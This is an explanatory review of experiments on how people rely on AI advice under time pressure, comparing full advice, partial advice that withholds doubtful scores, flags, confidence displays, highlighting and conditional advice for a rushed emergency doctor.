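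| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Approximate right answers in five minutes | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

When every photograph carried a bonus, many people collected it by choosing the option to answer for themselves and then entering the AI's answer. The targeted bonus worked better where people were likely to beat the AI, raising accuracy on those photographs from 50% to 57%. It also increased cognitive load, and people with more load completed fewer photographs. As the last row shows, they gave fewer right answers in total, but a higher share of their answers was right.

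All three groups had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how a deadline changes reliance. It does show that directing people to an AI's weak spots can use up the time they need for other decisions.

### When the decision itself is hard

The parts a system withholds are often difficult for people too. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) studied how difficulty affects reliance by having 34 people identify objects in noisy images. Participants had six seconds to answer alone, then saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 80% of the time and had another six seconds to answer again. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes and used it to sort each person's decisions into high and low workload.

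The odds that people resisted wrong advice were about a tenth as high on hard images, where the workload was high, as on easy ones. For example, someone who resisted 90% of wrong advice on easy images would resist only about 48% on hard ones. People were not significantly more likely to accept correct advice on hard images, so they had not started trusting everything. People with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on easy images, but less accurate than the AI alone on hard ones. Heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI made no significant difference.

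These results do not show that workload itself causes over-reliance, because a person who can't tell what is in a picture works harder and also has less reason to reject the AI's answer. The researchers also excluded 11 of their 45 recruits, who had each left more than ten responses incomplete, and these may have been the people who struggled most with the time limit.

People are especially bad at resisting wrong advice on hard decisions, so partial advice that hides a doubtful score should prevent more errors there. But people are also most likely to get hard decisions wrong on their own, so hiding the score may leave more of those errors uncorrected.

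### Emergency doctors against the clock

The experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues is the closest to the doctor's situation. In it, 35 medical professionals, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, judged whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For each of 12 patients, participants listened to a report lasting 91 seconds on average and had to finish within 30 seconds of its end, with a countdown on the screen.

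Participants judged three patients without AI and three with a display that organised the findings as the report mentioned them. For the other six, the same display also gave two recommendations when the report ended. A quarter of these recommendations were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The organised findings alone did not significantly improve decisions, but they were not significantly worse than findings with recommendations. Neither display changed how long participants took.

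In a third of the decisions for which the system had a recommendation, participants had answered and moved on to the next patient before it appeared. In about half of all decisions, they gave a first answer before they heard the examination findings, and they later changed only 11% of their answers.

It is hard to credit the recommendations with the whole improvement. Among answers that people settled on while the report was still playing, before any recommendation appeared, 64% were right in the condition with recommendations and 55% in the condition with organised findings alone, even though the displays were identical up to that point. The 64% is inflated because it leaves out people who later corrected a wrong answer, but there were too few of them to explain the whole gap. Decisions were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right.

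Early advice would reach doctors before they made up their minds, but the AI would have less information to base it on. A filter that withholds low-confidence advice would probably withhold more at the start of an emergency than at the end, so partial advice could contain the least when doctors are forming their first view.

### What a deadline does to partial advice

No published experiment, in emergency medicine or elsewhere, appears to compare full, partial and no advice both with and without a deadline. Mastrianni and colleagues gave every group a time limit, and they withheld recommendations by design rather than because they doubted the recommendations' reliability. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people made drone decisions in 4 or 15 seconds, with and without AI, but none received partial advice.

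The random-mix group in the puzzle experiments comes closest to partial advice, since its participants received no recommendation on about a third of their puzzles. If they had reacted to each arrangement as the other groups did, their score with a timer would have been the average of the other three groups' scores. That average is 0.67 in the main experiment, where they scored 0.73, and 0.69 in the earlier one, where they scored 0.65. So people who sometimes get advice may not behave like people who always or never do, but they did better than the average in one experiment and worse in the other. The main experiment's average is uncertain because only about 40 people in it worked without AI. The system also withheld advice at random, so participants could not infer anything about a puzzle from the lack of advice.

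Without a direct test, a rough model can combine the separate findings. Consider only the doubtful scores, which full advice displays and partial advice withholds. The doctor's accuracy on them is

- full advice: *k* × *r* + (1 − *k*) × *u*
- partial advice: *u* − *n*

where *u* is her accuracy alone, *k* is the share of doubtful scores she adopts in place of her own judgement, *r* is how often those scores are right, and *n* is the accuracy she loses because of the notice.

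For treatment decisions on the unreliable predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, *u* was 62% and *r* was 10%. Clinicians' accuracy with full and partial advice implies that *k* was about 23% and *n* was 7 points. In the main puzzle experiment, the timer raised over-reliance on early advice by 18 points and lowered accuracy without AI by 15 points. If time pressure affected the doctor by the same amounts, *k* would rise to 41% and *u* would fall to 47%.

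The table shows how many percentage points more accurate she would be on the doubtful scores with partial advice than with full advice.

| | 10% of withheld scores are right | 50% of withheld scores are right |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | +5 | −4 |
| Deadline, equally rushed under both policies | +8 | −8 |
| Deadline, but partial advice frees enough time to keep *u* at 62% | +23 | +7 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine results from clinicians and puzzle-solvers and depend on the assumption that a deadline does not change the effect of the notice. Even so, the quality of the filter appears to matter more when time is short. Rushed people adopt more bad scores, so hiding those scores prevents more errors. But when the filter hides a correct score, a rushed doctor is also less able to replace it.

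The last row shows that the benefit of partial advice depends on how the doctor uses the time it saves. At the speeds assumed in the first section, a doctor who accepts the two displayed scores without checking them has 65 seconds left for the heart, compared with 30 seconds for each cause without AI. If she compares both scores with her own judgement, she runs out of time before she reaches the heart. Under a deadline, partial advice therefore works best for someone who barely checks the displayed scores, but this habit would be dangerous if the system displayed a score for every cause.

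People seem to check less when they are short of time, but they may not use the time they save on the hardest part. The participants judging hotel reviews left a third of their 30 seconds unused, and the emergency doctors often answered before they heard all the findings. In the luggage experiment, people with less time gave up sooner on images where they had found nothing and did best where threats usually appeared. A doctor who searches that way might glance at the heart, see nothing obvious through the blur and move on.

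Placing the withheld cause at the top of the screen could make this less likely. The doctor would reach it while she still had most of her ninety seconds, and before she saw a pneumonia score of 84 that could readily explain the breathlessness. She would have less time to check the pneumonia and COPD scores, but if the filter works, those scores need the least checking.

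## Designs between a full recommendation and silence

Moving a withheld cause up the screen changes where the doctor looks first but doesn't help her assess the heart. Other designs give her some information about it without showing a bare score of 68. The table shows six of these designs for her patient, using invented displays.

| Design | What the doctor sees for the heart | What she still has to do |
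|---|---|---|
| Situation display | Measurements of heart size and fluid in the lungs, but no score | Decide what the measurements mean |
| Flag | "Look closely at the heart" | Make the whole judgement |
| Confidence display | "68, confidence low" | Decide how much the score is worth |
| Highlighting | 68, in orange | Decide whether to check it |
| Conditional advice | Nothing until she answers, then the AI's answer if it differs from hers | Judge the heart alone, and think again if they disagree |
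| Partial explanation | "Likely", with some of the reasons | Work out the rest of the reasons |

### Showing the situation or the action

A situation display shows what is happening, and an action display shows what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder made an early comparison of the two in a 2001 experiment, in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches while ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a situation display of the icing condition, and nine had an action display that showed them how to respond. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance more when it came from the action display.

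A wrong situation display may do less harm than a wrong recommendation because the pilot still has to work out what to do, and in doing so she might notice that the display doesn't match how the aircraft is handling. But this reasoning takes effort, and it can go wrong even when the display is right.

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, measured that effort with the NASA-TLX. Participants saw charts of a probe's planned trajectory, decided whether to land it on Mars, saw a computer's recommendation and then decided again. Two-thirds of them also began each mission with three screens about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and half of that group had to answer a question about each screen. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 90 people each time. The recommendation was always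 right in the first run and right 60% of the time in the second.

With the perfect computer, the extra screens made people's first choices better but had no significant effect on their final ones. People who hadn't seen the screens switched to the computer's answer, and final agreement was about 90% in every group. With the unreliable computer, people who knew more about the situation were significantly less likely to follow its wrong recommendations, though they still followed about 40% of them.

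People who saw the screens reported more effort and more mental demand in both runs. Srivastava and colleagues describe the added workload as small, but their participants had no deadline, and a doctor with ninety seconds may not be able to handle even a small increase. The extra effort also brings almost no benefit when the adviser is always right.

The screens had an unusual advantage in the second run because they showed the weather, and the computer failed only under particular weather conditions. People could therefore learn to predict its failures. A hospital display might help in a similar way by showing the doctor how blurred the X-ray is, but it would help less with errors that have no visible cause.

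Every participant on the Mars task eventually saw a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a situation display replaces one. Two experiments from earlier sections tested this. In one, organised findings alone did not significantly improve the emergency doctors' decisions. In the other, the students choosing vehicles took about two seconds longer with charts alone than with charts and a recommendation.

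Pilots who have to divert to another airport must gather facts about weather, fuel, runways and passengers before they can compare airports. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues worked with 32 professional pilots to compare recommendations with what they call continuous support, which helps at each stage of the decision instead of going straight to an answer. Continuous support let pilots reason forwards from the situation instead of backwards from a proposed airport, and they thought more about matters the system didn't cover. They decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. That result suggests the two may work better together than as alternatives, at least for people who know the job well.

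### Flagging a critical moment

A flag gives less information than a situation display because it only marks a decision as important. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested flags with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked those moments as critical without naming a move. In the rest, players had no help.

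Players made better moves at those moments with either kind of help, and the named move helped more. For strong players, the flag gave over 70% of the benefit of the named move. Weaker players got less from it, presumably because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help much if they can't find it.

The order changed on the moves that followed, where players made more mistakes and took longer to decide after a named move but played better after a flag. Poulidis and colleagues think named moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort, leaving them unprepared when the help stopped. One player, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, admitted to getting lazy and trusting the moves without calculating.

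Another possible explanation doesn't assume that players make less effort. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong engine's best move is best only if the player follows it up correctly. Suppose a sharp move wins 90% of the time if the player finds the next move and 30% of the time if he doesn't. If he finds it 40% of the time, the sharp move wins 54% of his games, so a quieter move that wins 65% would be better advice. A player who follows the engine into a position he doesn't understand will then play slowly and badly, however hard he thinks. Treatment advice could have the same weakness if it depends on monitoring that a busy ward can't provide.

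In the chess results, named moves saved players time on the advised decision, but players took longer on later moves, which offset some of the saving. An experiment that timed only the advised decision would overstate the time saved. Flags improved play by getting people to slow down and think. They direct effort, and there is no reason to expect them to reduce it. Poulidis and colleagues recommend named actions when speed matters most and the advice is reliable.

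A flag and an abstention notice both leave the decision to the person, but a flag can carry more information. The chess AI had found the best move and withheld it, so its flag was a strong hint that there was something to find. A hospital AI that can't read a blurred heart image can only report that its own score is poor. This may be why an abstention notice made the camera-trap volunteers slightly more accurate but didn't help the clinicians.

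### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence display shows the doubtful score too and lets the doctor decide which scores to trust. She might accept the two confident scores and check the third. At the speeds assumed in the first section, that takes 10 + 10 + 55 = 75 seconds, compared with 65 for partial advice, but she still sees a score that might be right. This works only if she can tell how reliable the AI's confidence is.

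Under good conditions, people can quickly learn to use an AI's confidence to judge whether its answers are right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task.

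| What the AI's confidence was like | Guesses right, trials 1–10 | Guesses right, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate midpoint (believe it above 50%) | 62% | 86% |
| Too high (believe it above 75%) | 55% | 87% |
| Too low (believe it above 25%) | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (believe it below 50%) | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula for perceived accuracy *v*, given the AI's stated confidence *c*:

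log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to confidence. After each trial, people change both in proportion to how surprised they were. When the AI's stated confidence is 50%, the second term is zero and only *b* matters. Participants with the overconfident AI started with *b* at 0.62, so they took "50% sure" to mean about 65% accurate. By the end, *b* was −1.9, and they took "50% sure" to mean about 13% accurate. They also became four or five times as sensitive to differences in the AI's stated confidence.

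Participants found reversed confidence much harder. By the end, 44% of those in that version were still performing poorly, compared with less than 15% in the others. Most of them had an estimated sensitivity to the confidence figure close to zero, which suggests they ended up ignoring it. Designers can hope that users will correct for a system that is always overconfident, but shouldn't expect them to cope with one that is most confident when it is wrong.

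These results look far better than those of the mineral-sorting experiments, in which people gained nothing from a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was. This is probably because those participants had evidence of their own and could neglect the aid's, while Li and Steyvers's participants had nothing else to use. Li and Steyvers's confidence figures were also much more informative than most real ones, since someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. The doctor has her own opinion, gets weaker signals from her adviser, and receives little feedback. She would also need to learn a separate correction for each cause, and perhaps another for blurred images. Li and Steyvers did not measure effort, so nobody knows how tiring this correction is or whether it becomes automatic after enough cases.

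A confidence display can also change people's confidence in their own judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then worked without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers.

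Only the cautious probabilities made people's own estimates better calibrated. According to the fitted curve, novices in that group who felt 90% sure were right about 65% of the time before practicing with the cautious AI and about 77% of the time afterward. All three groups became slightly more accurate at telling the cells apart, by similar amounts.

How well people's confidence matches their accuracy affects whether they discount advice correctly. By the earlier rule for yes-or-no questions, someone who feels 90% sure will overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time. This is a serious mistake if she is right only 65% of the time when she feels that sure, but nearly harmless if she is right 77% of the time. However, the display that taught people best described the AI poorly, and a user who took its cautious figures literally would give the AI too little weight while using it. A hospital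 might reasonably use such a display for training and a more accurate one on the ward.

### Hiding or highlighting doubtful text

When advice is a paragraph of text, a system can either mark doubtful claims or remove them. Do and Geyer (2025) compared the two approaches in *Hide or Highlight*, a study of 148 employees of their company. Participants read four short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. After each one, they judged whether a further statement about the person was true, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

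| What participants saw | Statements judged correctly | Trust in the AI (1–5) | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| Right facts highlighted in blue | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| Wrong facts removed, with "[..]" in their place | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

The vague version might replace "moved to Paris in 1950" with "moved to another country in the 1950s". People who saw text with removed or vague facts judged significantly more statements correctly than people who saw orange highlights, and they trusted the AI significantly more than any of the other three groups did. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding facts in these ways also calibrates trust better than plain text does, but the number of statements judged correctly did not differ significantly from the plain-text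 group.

The poor result for orange highlights is surprising because anyone who trusted them could have judged every statement correctly. The researchers treated labels made by human checkers as correct, so every orange fact was false and everything else was true. Removing the false facts gave people the same information, since a fact still in the text was true and a missing one was false, but people apparently made better use of it in that form. Some may have read the orange as emphasis, or found it odd that a system would print a claim it had marked as wrong.

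Treating every missing fact as false worked well here, but it would work less well with a real filter. If the filter also removes some true facts, readers who follow this rule will reject them. The same inference may have led the clinicians to miss conditions when the AI withheld its score. Do and Geyer's experiment shows what hiding could achieve with a perfect filter, but not how quickly that benefit shrinks as the filter gets worse. Highlighting should suffer less from errors, because readers can still see a true fact that the system has wrongly marked.

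Vague advice is also useful only for some tasks. An approximate date in a biography is better than a wrong one, but "give some diuretic" doesn't help a doctor who has to write down a dose.

Do and Geyer did not record workload ratings or times. Their closest measure of effort was whether people opened Wikipedia. The differences were not significant, although the low figure for orange highlights is suggestive. If it is real, people who saw these warnings checked less than people who saw plain text, even though warnings are meant to encourage checking.

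*Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) reports more favourable results for highlighting. Its participants preferred a style that coloured every phrase according to how factual it was likely to be, and they rated answers in this style easier to check than plain text. A full range of colours may be easier to understand than orange patches on plain text. But the rating could rise either because people check more efficiently or because they rely on the colours instead of checking. Showing the factuality scores also made people trust the system more, which is desirable only if the scores are accurate.

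### Advice only after a disagreement

With conditional advice, the person's answer, rather than the AI's confidence, determines what the system shows. The person decides first, and the system shows its answer only if the two differ. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the AI's answer beside the photographs and 40 with conditional advice. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

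The published breakdown of errors gives these accuracy figures.

| | First answers, before conditional advice | Final answers, conditional advice | Answers with advice always visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 88.3% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Pairs where the AI was right | 89.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Pairs where the AI was wrong | 74.4% | 62.4% | 71.7% |

Overall, the two kinds of advice did not differ significantly, and both were better than no advice. Conditional advice was significantly better when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong.

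Over all pairs, people's final answers matched the AI's slightly more often with conditional advice than with advice that was always visible, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Yet they accepted less of the conditional advice they saw. They accepted 59% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, compared with 94% and 28% when advice was always visible, though the difference for wrong answers was not significant. These lower rates may not mean that conditional advice made people more sceptical, because it appears only when someone has already reached the opposite conclusion, while advice that is always visible also covers the easy pairs on which nobody would disagree.

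Kokje and colleagues attribute the poor result on the AI's errors to people who made the same mistake as the AI and so saw no advice that might prompt them to reconsider. That can't be the whole explanation, because an AI that displayed the same mistake from the start wouldn't have corrected them either. The larger change came from people who had been right. Conditional advice led them to abandon enough correct answers to lower accuracy by 12 points, while advice that was always visible left accuracy within three points of people's first answers. People may be swayed more by a contradiction that appears alone, after they have answered, than by an answer that is visible throughout. Each figure for the AI's errors rests on only 258 judgements, so the true gap could easily be smaller.

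In this design, silence means that the AI agrees with the person. The published rates imply that when the two agreed, their answer was right 97.7% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI was right 64% of the time, and people switched to its answer 44% of the time. The doctor could therefore treat silence as mild reassurance, which she can't safely do after a notice that the AI has withheld a score. Combining the two designs would be dangerous unless she could tell the two kinds of silence apart.

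Conditional advice gives people little to read. By the same rates, a message appeared on about 15% of pairs. If the doctor disagreed with the AI that often and spent 15 seconds on each disagreement, conditional advice would add about seven seconds on average to the 120 she needs to assess three causes on her own. Comparing all three scores with her own view would add 45 seconds. But like Noti and Chen's policy, conditional advice comes too late for a 90-second deadline. Kokje and colleagues did not measure effort, so the saving in reading is only a calculation, and a disagreement might take far longer than 15 seconds to settle.

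They also tested advice on request, with 80 other people. Participants asked for it on 27% of pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same as with constant advice. They tended to follow the advice they asked for, even when it was wrong, probably because they had asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they missed correct advice that would have helped. Reading less advice for about the same accuracy might be worthwhile if deciding whether to ask is easy.

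In a third experiment, everyone saw the AI's answer, and 77 people could also see its similarity score for the two faces, either always or on request. People requested the score for only 13% of pairs, and they did worse on those pairs than on the others, mainly because they rejected correct advice. They seem to have requested it when they already doubted the AI, and a score of 64% did not settle that doubt.

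### Giving part of the explanation

A system can also show its full answer but only part of the reasoning, in the hope that people will notice any errors as they fill in the gap. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested it in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each person saw an AI's suggestion with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

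Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This does not fit well with the theory that the gap in a partial explanation makes people think, which predicts that partial explanations would work better than full ones. A simpler interpretation is that any explanation gives people something to check, and a longer one gives them more.

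That account also fits the tasks. Anyone can check a claimed path length by adding up the numbers, and most people can recognise a grammar rule. But in the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, people had to search through documents to check a step, and those who saw the AI's steps were more likely to abandon correct answers. An explanation seems to protect people when checking it is easier than solving the problem. The doctor can check "the heart is wider than half the chest" at a glance on a clear X-ray, but on a blurred one the explanation is as hard to check as the score.

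In both studies, people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, gained more from the explanations. A tired doctor at the end of a night shift may behave like someone with less need for cognition. The published findings cover over-reliance and performance, but do not show whether a partial explanation takes less effort than a full one. A partial explanation is shorter to read, but a reader who takes it seriously has to work out the missing parts.

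### Effort side by side

The experiments used tasks too different to allow ranking the designs by measured effort, so the middle column of this table uses the times assumed in the first section: 40 seconds for the doctor to judge a cause, 10 to accept a score, 15 to reconcile a score with her own view and 5 to read a notice. Where a design marks or replaces only the heart failure score, she accepts the other two.

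| Design | Seconds for all three causes | What researchers measured about effort |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on the heart | 65 | Thinking time in chess, longer after a named move |
| Confidence display | 75 | Nothing |
| Highlighted score | 75 | Ratings of how easy text was to check, and visits to a source |
| Situation display for every cause | Up to 120 | NASA-TLX ratings, with more effort and mental demand |
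| Conditional advice | 127 | Nothing |

Partial advice takes 65 seconds on the same assumptions, as long as the flag. Neither saves someone in a hurry any of the work of judging the heart, so her choice between them depends on what she can learn about the heart from the message. A situation display would fit into 90 seconds only if it cut the time to judge each cause from 40 seconds to 30. That seems possible if the display replaces a search through the patient's file, but less likely if it adds three more screens.

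The 75-second figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that the doctor trusts the high-confidence scores and checks the low-confidence one. If she ignores the confidence figures, as the people sorting minerals did, the advice works like ordinary full advice, and she either accepts the bad score or runs out of time checking all three. Withholding the bad score prevents her from accepting it, whether or not she reads the label.
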